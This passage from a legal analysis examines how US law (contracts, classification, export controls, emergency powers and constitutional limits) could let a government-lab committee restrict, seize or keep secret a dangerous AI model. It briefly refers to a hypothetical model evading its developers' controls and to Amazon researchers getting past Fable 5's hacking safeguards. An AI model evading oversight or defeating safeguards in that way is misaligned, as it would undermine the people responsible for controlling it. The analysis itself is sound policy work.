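Lin and the D.C. Circuit also disagreed about whether the matter was urgent enough to excuse the lack of notice. In August, the D.C. Circuit had ruled that the Pentagon should have notified Hesai, a Chinese technology company, before labeling it a Chinese military company. Lin relied on that decision. A month later, the D.C. Circuit excused the lack of notice to Anthropic, partly because war with Iran had begun within days of the dispute. Lin's reasoning is more convincing here, since the Pentagon gave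 itself 180 days to remove Claude and kept using it in the meantime.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Such petitions rarely succeed, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer thought this one had a better chance than most because of the dissent and the conflict with the California ruling. The petition was still pending in mid-November. National Law Review reported no further action in the California case since Lin's permanent injunction.

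### What exclusion can do to a lab

The § 4713 designation remains in force for now. Contractors whose agreements include the relevant FAR clause may have to report their use of Claude and stop using it "as part of the performance of the contract". It is unclear whether that phrase covers uses such as a payroll program with Claude built in. Some contractors may drop Anthropic completely to be safe, so the designation could reduce the use of Claude more than the law requires.

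Exclusion can cost a lab a lot of money. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would eliminate 50–100% of its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than a hundred corporate customers had contacted it with doubts. But the D.C. Circuit noted that the company's valuation had reportedly risen above $900 billion after the exclusion. Lin gave Anthropic's growth little weight because her injunction had been protecting the company since March. Both points are fair, so it is hard to say how much the § 4713 designation would have hurt the company without that injunction.

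The pressure would be greater on a lab that depended on government customers. A lab that earns most of its money elsewhere can accept the loss, and excluding it gives the government little control over what it does next. The designation removes Claude from government work, but it achieves very little of order A because Anthropic can still train and release any model it likes. It achieves even less of order B because the government gives up access to a model instead of gaining it. The government seems to have felt this loss. By April, the White House was discussing cooperation on Anthropic's new Mythos model, and the National Security Agency and NASA had reportedly begun using it.

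Hegseth's ban on "any commercial activity" would have been far more powerful. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell cloud services to the Pentagon and supply computing power to Anthropic. If they had obeyed the ban as he wrote it, Anthropic might have lost the computers it needs to train and run its models, a result close to order C. But the government admitted in court that no statute authorized the ban. The § 4713 designation limits what contractors use in their government work but doesn't stop them from renting computers to Anthropic.

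If a joint committee's authority rests on a contract, the government can carry out a threat to exclude a lab only once, because a lab that loses the contract no longer has to obey the committee.

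## Classification and security clearances

A government contract can also bring part of a lab's work under federal secrecy rules, which matters most for order D. Suppose the ten-seat committee learns that a model may be evading its developers' controls, and votes 6–4 to keep this secret. The committee's minutes and the government's tests of the model could reveal it, and so could a memo by the lab's researchers, the model's weights, and the training method. Classification mainly protects the government's information, and the memo, weights, and training method usually belong to the company.

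### What officials may classify

The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) contains the general rules. Officials may classify information only if it meets four conditions:

1. **Authority.** The person who classifies it is the President, the Vice President or a government official with authority to do so.
2. **Government connection.** The government owns or controls the information, or someone produced it by or for the government.
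3. **Subject.** It falls into one of eight categories, such as weapons systems, intelligence methods, or scientific and technological matters "relating to the national security".
4. **Damage.** The official can describe the damage to national security that disclosure could reasonably cause.

Under the first condition, a committee vote can't classify information. Company executives can't hold classification authority, so an official who does would have to make the decision, and the document would carry that official's name or identifier and the reason for classification.

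The committee's minutes and the government's test results would probably meet all four conditions for classification. President Trump's June 2026 order already provides for a classified process to measure how good models are at cyber operations. A lab might therefore have to keep secret the government's finding that its model is dangerous, while remaining free to publish its own test showing the same thing.

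The lab's memo, weights and training method would normally fail the second condition, however much they matter to national security, because a lab that trains a model with its own money on its own computers has produced it for itself and not for the government. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that the government has no standing authority to classify AI research as such, and that Congress would have to create it.

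### How a lab's work could become classified

The simplest route to classification is a contract under which the lab develops something for the government. If a contractor's employee produces information that seems to need classification, the contractor must protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain is a defense contractor, so officials might have been able to classify the memo about Agent-4 before the whistleblower leaked it. That would depend on whether the research was part of the government's project or OpenBrain's own.

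A lab could also train a model on classified documents. Under the executive order, anyone who restates classified information or generates it "in new form" must carry the classification over. If the model could reproduce the classified information, the lab would probably have to treat the weights as classified, and no official would need to make a new classification decision.

Order B is a harder case because the government controls any copy of the weights on its own computers. The executive order classifies information rather than particular copies, so officials could argue that the lab's identical copy had become classified too. But the executive order doesn't define "control", and separate rules for cleared contractors favor the lab. Under those rules, information that a contractor develops outside a classified contract can be classified only if it incorporates classified information the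 contractor had already received, or if the government first acquires a "proprietary interest" in it.

Buying the weights would give the government such an interest, but a license to run the model probably wouldn't. Defense agencies have used Claude since 2024, apparently without claiming that their use made Anthropic's commercial models secret.

### Secrecy for the wrong reasons

The executive order forbids officials from classifying information to conceal violations of law, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition. They also may not classify basic scientific research not clearly related to national security. Under that rule, they could not classify a general paper on why neural networks learn, but they might be able to classify one on training models to attack power grids.

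The order bans classifying information to restrain competition, which matters for a committee that includes one company's executives. If they persuaded an official to classify a training method to keep it from a rival, the official would be violating the order.

Officials could often get around these bans by giving another reason for classifying a document. Suppose a memo shows that a model can break into power grids and that the lab broke the law while testing it. Officials could classify the memo because it describes the model's hacking ability, even if they cared more about hiding the lab's violation.

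People with authorized access may challenge a classification and appeal to a panel of officials from several departments. The order tells agencies to protect challengers from retribution, and officials who knowingly classify something improperly can lose their jobs. But the President can overrule the panel, and nobody can sue to enforce the order.

### Two statutes that reach private work

#### Restricted data and the *Progressive* case

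The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 moved the atomic bomb program from the Army to a five-member civilian commission. It also kept the Manhattan Project's strict controls on information, according to Arvin Quist's *Security Classification of Information* (2002). The Act, which Congress rewrote in 1954, protects "restricted data", a category that covers the design, manufacture and use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material, and the use of that material to produce energy.

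Restricted data is "born secret", meaning it is classified from the moment someone creates it, without any decision by an official, even if it belongs to a private company. Secrecy News identified two cases in which the government classified privately generated information under the Atomic Energy Act. One was SILEX, a process for enriching uranium, and the other was a technology similar to an existing method of separating isotopes with lasers.

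The main court test came in 1979. Howard Morland had interviewed scientists and Department of Energy employees for a *Progressive* magazine article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government argued that even though his information was publicly available, he had combined concepts that nobody had disclosed together before. A federal judge in Wisconsin temporarily blocked publication. The government dropped the case after another newspaper published a letter containing similar information, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

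Zhang and Henderson apply the case to AI in *AI “Born Secret”?*. They argue that if a model's weights contain nuclear weapons information that users can extract, the weights themselves might be restricted data. This is most likely when anyone can download the weights, because filters are hard to enforce once users have their own copy. If a lab keeps the weights private and can block dangerous answers, perhaps only the answers would be restricted data.

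Bullock and colleagues write that the Department of Energy could issue rules requiring permits for models that fail certain safety tests, treating those models as likely to produce restricted data. Such rules might face free speech challenges, and the government might struggle to prove in advance that a lab had "reason to believe" its model would be used to harm the country.

Zhang and Henderson think that last obstacle is easier to overcome than it looks. The judge in the *Progressive* case largely assumed the magazine had "reason to believe" once he found the information harmful, and AI companies have publicly warned that their models might help people build nuclear weapons. Still, a single 1979 ruling that was never reviewed on appeal is weak support for a licensing system. The Act also wouldn't cover ordinary training methods or evidence that a model disobeys its developers, because neither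 is nuclear information.

#### Secrecy orders on inventions

The Invention Secrecy Act applies to technology of any kind, but it takes effect only when someone applies for a patent. Under the U.S. Code's *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent*, if the Commissioner of Patents thinks that publishing an application might harm national security, he shows it to defense agencies. If an agency head concludes that publication would do harm, the Commissioner must order the applicant to keep the invention secret and must withhold the patent. This applies even if the government has no property interest in the invention.

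The order lasts up to a year, and the Commissioner must renew it if the agency still considers it necessary. An order issued during a declared national emergency continues until six months after the emergency ends. The applicant can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce.

The applicant can claim compensation for damage caused by the secrecy order and for the government's use of the invention. If they and the agency can't agree on a sum, the agency may pay up to 75% of what it considers fair, and the applicant can sue for more. Someone who willfully discloses the invention despite the order can go to prison for up to two years and may forfeit any claim for compensation.

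A secrecy order could therefore cover a new training method, but only if the lab tried to patent it, and labs can keep their methods as trade secrets instead. An order is even less likely to cover model weights, because a patent application describes how an invention works and would not normally include billions of numbers.

| Source of secrecy | What it requires | Could it cover weights? | Could it cover training methods? |
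|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 13526 | A government connection and a decision by an authorized official | Yes, for example if the government buys them | Yes, if the lab develops them for the government |
| Atomic Energy Act | Data about nuclear weapons or nuclear material | Possibly, if users can extract such data | Not ordinary ones |
| Invention Secrecy Act | A patent application and a secrecy order | Very unlikely | Yes, if the lab applies for a patent |

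### When a journalist has the memo

The executive order's penalties apply to officials, contractors and others who work under government licenses or grants, but not to a journalist who receives a leaked memo. The Espionage Act of 1917 covers more people, but Mark and Scher note that prosecutors risk revealing further secrets at trial, so officials often prefer to discipline leakers internally.

The government would need a court order to prevent publication. Courts presume that such an order, called a prior restraint, is unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop the *New York Times* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. Justice Stewart would have required proof that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people.

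Mark and Scher doubt that speculative AI risks would meet this standard. They wrote in September 2025 that AI had not yet demonstrated its destructive potential as nuclear weapons had. The 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face gives the government better evidence of what AI agents can do. But a memo warning that a model is out of control doesn't explain how to build one, whereas the government claimed that Morland's article explained how a bomb works. Order D would therefore be very hard to enforce against a newspaper that had obtained the memo.

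The government would have a better chance of blocking publication of a model's weights than of its training algorithms. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms, which people can read and discuss, but not the weights. In 1996 a federal court in California treated the source code of an encryption program as speech, but the Supreme Court has never settled whether source code is speech.

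The most effective form of order D is an agreement with the people who already know the secret. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), a former CIA officer had promised to let the agency review anything he wrote about it, but published a book without permission. The Supreme Court let the government take his profits, even though the government had not claimed that the book revealed classified information. If lab employees signed similar agreements, the government could act against them directly without relying on the company, but it would have no such claim against employees who hadn't signed.

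### Who can see the evidence

A person generally needs three things to see classified information: an official decision that they are eligible, usually called a clearance; a signed nondisclosure agreement; and a "need to know". Need to know means an official has determined that the person requires the information to help perform "a lawful and authorized governmental function". The five executives' access would therefore depend partly on whether the committee was doing lawful government work. In an emergency, an agency head can share classified information with someone who lacks a clearance, but only to respond to an imminent threat to life or to defend the homeland.

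None of these rules determines who may vote. An executive without a clearance could still take part, but might not get to see the test results before voting on whether to shut down a model.

The government has wide discretion over security clearances. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), a laborer at a submarine base lost his job after the Navy denied him a clearance because of his criminal record and past drinking problems. The Supreme Court ruled 5–3 that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could not review the merits of the denial. Justice Blackmun wrote that nobody has a right to a clearance and that the responsible agency makes such judgments unless Congress specifically provides otherwise. Some courts still hear constitutional claims, such as an allegation that officials revoked a clearance to punish speech.

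This discretion could give the government a majority in the ten-seat example. If the committee's rules required every voting member to have a clearance, and the government revoked one executive's, the five officials could outvote the four remaining executives. To prevent this, the lab could insist on a clause that suspends voting until it has replaced the missing member.

The company also needs its own clearance. The conditions include having enough cleared employees to carry out the security rules and not posing an unacceptable risk to national security, according to CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces federal regulations. The company's security officials must normally be US citizens, under the eCFR's *§ 117.7 Procedures*. A lab with many foreign researchers might have to keep some of its experts out of the committee's work.

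### Government Security Committees

Federal rules already give government-approved people power inside some private companies. They apply when a company with foreign owners or investors wants to do classified work. The eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, describes several arrangements, depending on how much control the foreign investor has:

- **Security control agreement.** The foreign investor doesn't control the company but is entitled to representation on its board. At least one cleared US citizen must serve as an outside director.
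- **Special security agreement.** The foreign investor effectively owns or controls the company. It keeps a voice on the board but can't have a majority.
- **Proxy agreement or voting trust.** Cleared US citizens approved by the government take over the foreign owner's voting rights and join the board. The owner may keep the right to approve a few major decisions, such as a merger or the sale of the company's assets.

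Under any of these arrangements, the company must set up a permanent Government Security Committee within its board. Its members are normally the outside directors, proxy holders or trustees, and company officers who sit on the board and have clearances. The outsiders must live in the United States and have had no previous involvement with the company, its affiliates or the foreign owner.

The committee makes sure the company protects classified information, investigates violations and reports them. It also oversees the company's security officer, whose appointment needs the chair's approval. Government officials meet with the committee at least once a year, and the chair sends them an annual compliance report.

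This arrangement is a useful precedent for a joint committee because the government helps decide who sits on a private company's board. But government officials don't sit on the company's security committee, and that committee's job is to protect classified information. Under the safeguarding rules, it could object to the release of a model that might reveal secrets, but not to one that was dangerous for other reasons.

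A proxy agreement goes much further because the proxy holders exercise nearly all the owner's power, including over business decisions that have nothing to do with secrecy. An American-owned lab has no foreign owner whose votes it could transfer to proxy holders, though its shareholders could agree to something similar. Companies currently accept these restrictions because they want classified work. A lab that no longer wanted such work could give up its clearance, and it would then no longer have this reason to keep the committee.

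### A secret model can keep running

If officials bought Agent-4's weights and validly classified them, OpenBrain could no longer publish them. It would have to store them in approved facilities and let only cleared staff handle them, which might slow its research. Export controls could separately restrict sending the weights abroad. For a company that planned to release its weights publicly, classification would achieve part of order A. But OpenBrain could keep running Agent-4 inside the approved facilities, because classification rules cover how a company protects a model, not whether the company uses it.

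Classification wouldn't achieve order B either, since the government would have to buy the weights before it could classify them. Secrecy could also make order C harder to carry out. The committee might have evidence that a rival's model was about to become equally dangerous, but it couldn't show that evidence to the rival's executives until they had clearances. If the rival sued, the government might use the state secrets privilege to keep the evidence out of court. The government would still need another law authorizing it to stop the rival's training.

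## Export controls and emergency powers

Export controls can apply to technology that a company developed with its own money, even if no official has classified it and the company has no government contract. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used them to bar foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone. As far as the public record shows, this is the closest the government has come to carrying out order A against an unwilling lab.

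### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both use the same underlying model. Anthropic made Fable 5 available to the public with strong safeguards against hacking, and gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to a small group of partners for defensive work. On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Amodei that Anthropic would need a license to export either model or to transfer it to any "foreign person" anywhere. This included Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

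Anthropic disabled both models late that day in response to the letter, which is why Fable 5 disappeared in June. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the order took effect immediately and that Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

Lutnick lifted the restrictions in two steps. On June 26 he cleared Mythos 5 for more than 100 American institutions and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign staff. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) noted that this letter didn't mention Fable 5. On June 30 a third letter ended the license requirement for both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

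Lutnick's first letter gave no reason for the restrictions. Anthropic traces them to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past Fable 5's safeguards and made it find software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. In Anthropic's tests, much weaker models could write the same demonstration. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported that David Sacks alleged Amodei had refused to fix the problem. It also reported suspicions that a China-linked group had used Mythos.

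Officials also had an older complaint about who had access to Mythos. The Spokesman-Review's *How Anthropic lost the White House’s trust* reports that the administration approved a list of 111 organizations to receive the model, then learned that roughly 50 others already had it. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A person close to Anthropic disputed parts of this account.

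Some later coverage linked the controls to Anthropic's refusal to give the government unrestricted access to its models. The June reports don't describe a demand for such access, so the link may come from confusing this episode with the Pentagon dispute.

During the negotiations, Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks Amazon's method in over 99% of cases. It also promised the government earlier access to major new models, staff to help test them and a significant amount of computing power. Officials had imposed something close to order A, and the negotiations got them a voluntary version of part of order B.

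Lutnick said afterwards that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. But ten days before his first letter, Trump had signed an order whose section on frontier models expressly did not authorize mandatory approval, so Commerce needed another legal basis for requiring it.

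### How a rule about foreigners stopped a model at home

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) covers "dual-use" items, meaning civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the detailed rules.

If a lab in California shows controlled technology or source code to a French engineer in the same building, these rules treat it as an export to France, known as a "deemed export". The lab needs no license to share the same material with US citizens, permanent residents or refugees, because they don't count as foreign persons.

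Commerce can also impose a license requirement on a single company without publishing a rule, by notifying the company in an "is-informed" letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly for chips and chipmaking equipment going to China. In April 2025, for example, Commerce told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell its H20 chips there.

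Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that the letters don't require formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary license applications (S&P Global, 2026).

Anthropic faced serious penalties if it misjudged a user's nationality. A willful violation of ECRA can bring a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison, far more than under Title I of the Defense Production Act, so switching the models off was the safe choice. A lab that could check nationality could have kept serving Americans, so a similar letter will have less effect within the US if labs build such checks.

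### Was the letter lawful?

Lutnick cited a section of ECRA that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. He also cited a BIS rule on items that might reach the military-intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies several weaknesses in his use of these provisions.

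The Export Control Reform Act defines technology as information necessary for developing, producing or using something else, but Commerce Secretary Lutnick never identified what the two models were necessary for. The military-intelligence rule applies to particular countries, but his letter covered every foreigner.

The biggest problem is that most customers never receive a copy of the model. They send it questions over the internet and get answers back. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, BIS said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. A bill called the Remote Access Security Act, still pending at the end of June, would give BIS power over remote access, which its sponsors evidently thought it didn't already have.

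In the section on emerging technologies, Congress also directed officials to identify such technologies through a process that involves several agencies and public comment. In *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026), two Democrats and two Republicans asked Lutnick whether he had followed this process and, if not, why he thought he could skip it.

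The government's best defense is probably that a model's answers can be controlled exports, whether or not the model itself is. If Fable 5 writes working attack code for a user in another country, for example, export law might control that code. Mayer Brown considers this narrower reading of the letter possible. That reading would justify blocking certain answers more easily than blocking the whole model, though officials could reply that nobody can reliably predict which answers a model will give.

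No court decided these legal questions. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. It dropped the case by July 7, after the government withdrew the restrictions, according to *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026).

A future challenger would also face ECRA's limits on lawsuits. The Administrative Procedure Act normally lets courts overturn agency decisions that are arbitrary or contrary to law, but ECRA exempts most export control decisions from that Act. A lab could still argue that Commerce had violated the Constitution, for example by punishing it for criticizing officials. It could also argue that Commerce had clearly exceeded its powers, but the Supreme Court said in 2025 that such claims rarely succeed.

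### The 2025 rule on weights

The Commerce Department has a stronger claim to control exports of model weights than to control remote access, because someone who receives the weights has the model itself. In January 2025, in President Biden's last week in office, the department published the "AI diffusion" rule. It required a license to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, with exceptions for companies based in the United States and certain allied countries.

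The rule didn't cover weights that anyone could download, because export controls generally don't apply to published information. So if Lutnick's theory is right, a lab might need a license to let a Canadian use its model, but not to publish the model's weights.

In May 2025, before companies had to comply with most of the rule, the Trump administration announced plans to rescind it. Mayer Brown wrote in June 2026 that the administration had adopted a policy of not enforcing it. A new version would have an advantage over private letters because every lab would know the threshold in advance. But Kessler told Congress that he didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security".

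### What a committee could do with export controls

In the ten-seat example, the committee could recommend an is-informed letter, but a Commerce official would have to send it. For order A, the letter could stop a lab from offering a model to foreigners or, if the lab couldn't tell foreigners from Americans, to anyone. OpenBrain could still use Agent-4 internally, but it would have to keep its foreign employees away from the model.

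The same restriction could seriously harm a rival under order C. If the rival employs many foreign researchers, it might have to remove them from a training run, which could delay the run by months. It could still finish the run with American staff.

Such an order is more worrying under ECRA than under the Defense Production Act, because ECRA limits court review, so the rival would have fewer legal claims to bring against it.

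A license requirement doesn't give the government a copy of the weights, so the requirement can support order B only as leverage, though the leverage is considerable. On the day Lutnick eased the restrictions on Mythos 5, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Kessler later told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the path in the June executive order. Labs still have a legal right to refuse the voluntary framework, but refusing could lead BIS to restrict their models.

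Export controls offer little support for order D. Commerce doesn't publish its is-informed letters, and the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) generally protects license applications from public disclosure, but Anthropic announced the June restrictions the same day it received them.

### Statutes that need an emergency

Several older laws give the President stronger powers in a crisis. Their triggers differ:

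| Law | What must happen first | What the President may then do |
|---|---|---|
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) | He declares a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad | Block or prohibit transactions involving property in which foreigners have an interest |
| Communications Act, section 606(c) | He proclaims a war, a threat of war, a disaster or another national emergency | Close or take over radio stations and some transmitting devices |
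| Communications Act, section 606(d) | He proclaims a state or threat of war involving the United States | Close or take over facilities for wire communication |
| Selective Service Act, section on industry | A company refuses or fails to fill an order for military articles or materials | Take over its plant to produce them |
| Industrial mobilization law in Title 10 of the U.S. Code | War has begun or is imminent, and a company refuses a military order | Take over a plant that can make military supplies |

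#### IEEPA and the tariff ruling

IEEPA, passed in 1977, is the basis for most US economic sanctions. It requires a foreign threat, which makes it awkward for order A, because a model that escapes its American developer's control is a domestic danger, at least at first. The President would have a better case if foreign spies were trying to steal the weights or foreign hackers were using the model.

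A foreign person or country would also need to have an interest in the property the president wanted to control. Officials might point to the lab's foreign investors. In *Global Relief Foundation v. O'Neill* (2002), a federal appeals court allowed the government to freeze an Illinois charity's assets because foreigners had a beneficial interest in them. But the charity held its money to help people abroad, while a company normally doesn't hold its property on behalf of its shareholders. A court might therefore reject the comparison, especially if foreigners owned only a small stake in the lab.

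Congress also largely exempted information from IEEPA. In 1988 it barred the President from using the Act to restrict trade in "informational materials" such as books and films. In 1994 it extended the exemption to all formats and means of transmission. Two federal judges relied partly on this exemption in 2020 when they blocked restrictions on TikTok, a Chinese-owned video app.

A chatbot's essays and translations look like informational materials. Weights are harder to classify because a file of numbers contains information, but people use it to run a machine. The exception also leaves out some exports controlled to prevent terrorism or the spread of weapons, which might include attack code. ECRA carries over IEEPA's exceptions, so a lab could make the same argument against an is-informed letter. That may be why Legion cited both statutes, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion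 LegalTech sues US* (2026).

On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court held 6–3 in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that IEEPA doesn't authorize tariffs. President Trump had imposed tariffs on goods from most countries under the statute's power to "regulate" imports. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that tariffs are a form of tax, that the Constitution gives the taxing power to Congress, and that IEEPA's long list of powers mentions neither tariffs nor duties.

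The ruling helps a lab less than it might seem. IEEPA does mention the power to "prevent or prohibit" transactions, which the government would probably use against an AI company. Justice Kavanaugh observed in dissent that the President could still block imports completely. For order C, the President could in theory stop a rival from importing chips made in Taiwan, which would hurt the rival's next training run more than its current one.

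A lab could also use the Court's reasoning. Roberts and two other justices relied in part on the "major questions" doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to say so clearly when it gives away a power of vast importance. The three liberal justices in the majority thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough. A lab therefore couldn't count on a majority for the doctrine, but it could argue that a 1977 sanctions law doesn't mention shutting down an American company's software.

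IEEPA provides almost no authority for order B, because it lets the President confiscate property only during armed hostilities or after a foreign attack, and only from foreigners who took part. It also provides no secrecy power for order D.

#### Closing communications facilities

Bullock and colleagues thought section 606(c) might let the President seize or shut down servers, though they considered this unlikely. The section's wording makes their reading doubtful. Apart from radio stations, it covers only devices that emit radio waves and are "suitable for use as a navigational aid beyond five miles". Congress added those words in 1951 so that the President could silence signals that enemy aircraft might follow, and a server in a data center would be useless for guiding aircraft.

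Section 606(d) looks more useful because the Communications Act defines wire communication to include related facilities and services. That definition might cover a data center that sends a model's answers to customers over fiber-optic cables. If so, the President could cut the data center off from its customers, which would achieve part of order A, or let a government department take control of it. Taking control might give officials physical access to the model weights stored there and so help with order B.

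For order C, the link to communication is much weaker, because a company can train a model without communicating with the public. The President would also need to proclaim an actual or threatened war involving the United States. A dangerous model wouldn't be enough by itself. The government must pay just compensation if it uses or takes control of a facility.

#### Taking over a plant

The Selective Service Act can apply in peacetime, but only to orders for articles or materials that Congress has authorized exclusively for the armed forces or the nuclear weapons program. Under the Title 10 law, the Defense Department can order products that a company is merely capable of producing. That could cover weights the lab has never sold, or a retrained version of its model, if a court accepted either as a product.

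The Title 10 law leaves unclear whether "time of war" requires a declaration by Congress. In *United States v. Averette* (1970), the military's highest court held that the same phrase in another law requires one. A President could avoid that problem by finding that war was imminent, and judges would probably be reluctant to reject that finding.

Both laws punish refusal with up to three years in prison, and both require the government to pay for anything it takes. They fit order B best and are nearly useless for order A, because they let the President take over a plant to make something but not to leave it idle. A rival could defeat order C by delivering what the government requested, unless officials deliberately requested more than it could deliver.

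If officials seized a lab's data center, they would get its machines and perhaps its model weights. They would still need people who knew how to run them, and neither law requires the lab's researchers to stay.

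## Who may lawfully hold a vote

If a new law or order made the committee's 6–4 vote binding without any official having to act on it, the five company executives might not be allowed to vote, because the Constitution restricts who may exercise federal power.

Those restrictions matter little when OpenBrain's executives vote to switch off their own model, but they become a problem when the executives' votes help impose an order on someone who objects, especially a rival under order C.

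### When a voter becomes an officer

The Constitution's Appointments Clause sets the process for appointing "Officers of the United States." The President nominates principal officers, such as cabinet secretaries, and the Senate confirms them. Congress may let the President, a court or the head of a department appoint inferior officers without Senate confirmation. The clause does not allow a lab's board of directors to appoint either kind of officer.

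Two Supreme Court cases supply most of the definition of an officer. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), leaders of Congress had chosen four of the six voting members of the Federal Election Commission. The Court held that anyone with "significant authority pursuant to the laws of the United States" is an officer, so a commission chosen this way could not write binding rules or sue people, though it could still gather and publish information. *Lucia v. SEC* (2018) concerned an administrative judge whom the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had picked to hear a fraud case. The Court held that he was also an officer because he held a continuing post created by law and had real discretion over the hearing.

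The word "continuing" excludes people who do an occasional job for the government. In 1879 the Court held that a surgeon who examined pension applicants when asked was not an officer. An executive who joined one emergency vote might rely on that case, but a member of a standing committee that decides for months which models may run could not, even if the committee met for only an hour a week.

People from outside government can still vote alongside officials if the right person appoints them. In 1890 Congress created a commission to select and acquire land for Rock Creek Park in Washington. Its members were two Army engineers and three citizens whom the President nominated and the Senate confirmed. The Supreme Court upheld the arrangement in 1893. Congress could create a joint committee in the same way, but the President would have to choose the lab executives, because a law that forced him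 to accept the company's list would in effect let the company choose.

### Final decisions and who can reverse them

Being properly appointed as an inferior officer isn't enough if nobody can overrule the officer's decisions. In *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), patent judges appointed by the Secretary of Commerce could cancel a patent, and no Senate-confirmed official could review their decision. The Supreme Court held 5–4 that inferior officers can't have such unreviewable power. It fixed this by letting the head of the patent office, whom the Senate confirms, review their rulings.

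*Kennedy v. Braidwood Management* (2025) had the opposite outcome, on facts much closer to those of a joint committee. A task force of 16 volunteer medical experts recommends preventive care, and insurers must cover whatever it rates highly enough. The Court held 6–3 that the members are inferior officers whom the Secretary of Health and Human Services may appoint, because he can dismiss them at will and block their recommendations before they take effect. The Court reached this conclusion even though the statute calls the task force "independent".

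If Congress let the Secretary of Commerce appoint all ten members of the example committee, a 6–4 vote that nobody could reverse would be unlawful under *Arthrex*. The vote would probably be lawful under *Braidwood* if the Secretary could dismiss the members and review their decision before it took effect, but the Secretary would then have the final say.

### Government power in private hands

If the executives vote as private persons instead, the limits on delegating congressional power apply. The general nondelegation rule, which also covers delegations to agencies, is lenient. Congress only has to supply an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency, and the Supreme Court has struck down laws for lacking one only in 1935. A law that let an agency restrict AI models that endanger power grids would easily satisfy this test.

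The rule on delegating power to private parties is stricter. *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936) concerned a statute that let the producers of two-thirds of the country's coal and representatives of most miners set maximum working hours for the whole industry. The Supreme Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form", because the people setting the rules often had interests opposed to those of the companies bound by them.

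Congress rewrote the law so that boards of coal producers could only propose minimum prices, which a federal commission could approve, reject or change. The Supreme Court upheld this version in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940). Private persons may therefore help an agency as long as they work under its "authority and surveillance".

The Court applied the same test in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had asked a private company to manage a fund that subsidizes phone and internet service, and to make the forecasts used to set the fee that carriers pay. The company had no say over policy, and the Court upheld the arrangement because the FCC appointed the company's board, approved its budget and could revise its forecasts before they took effect.

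### Horses, brokers and the timing of review

The hardest current question is how early an agency must get involved, and the main cases are about horse racing. In 2020 Congress gave a private nonprofit, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, power to write and enforce national rules on doping and racetrack safety under FTC supervision. A 2022 amendment let the FTC change any of the Authority's rules, and the appeals courts agree that this made the rule-writing lawful.

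Courts disagree about enforcement. In *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black*, decided June 11, 2026, the federal appeals court in New Orleans (the Fifth Circuit) struck down the enforcement powers of the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, a private body. The Authority could investigate, search, subpoena, fine and sue without asking the FTC. The FTC could review fines, but only after the Authority had done most of the enforcement, and the FTC had no role in lawsuits. Judge Stuart Kyle Duncan, writing for the court, compared this to a city that lets private car enthusiasts stop and ticket speeding drivers and has the police review the fines later.

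The Sixth Circuit had reached the opposite result in December 2025. Chief Judge Jeffrey Sutton wrote that the Authority "lacks the final say" over both rules and enforcement, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sixth Circuit Again Finds Horseracing Safety Law Constitutional* (2025). He relied on the FTC's power to review penalties from scratch and to make rules limiting how the Authority investigates.

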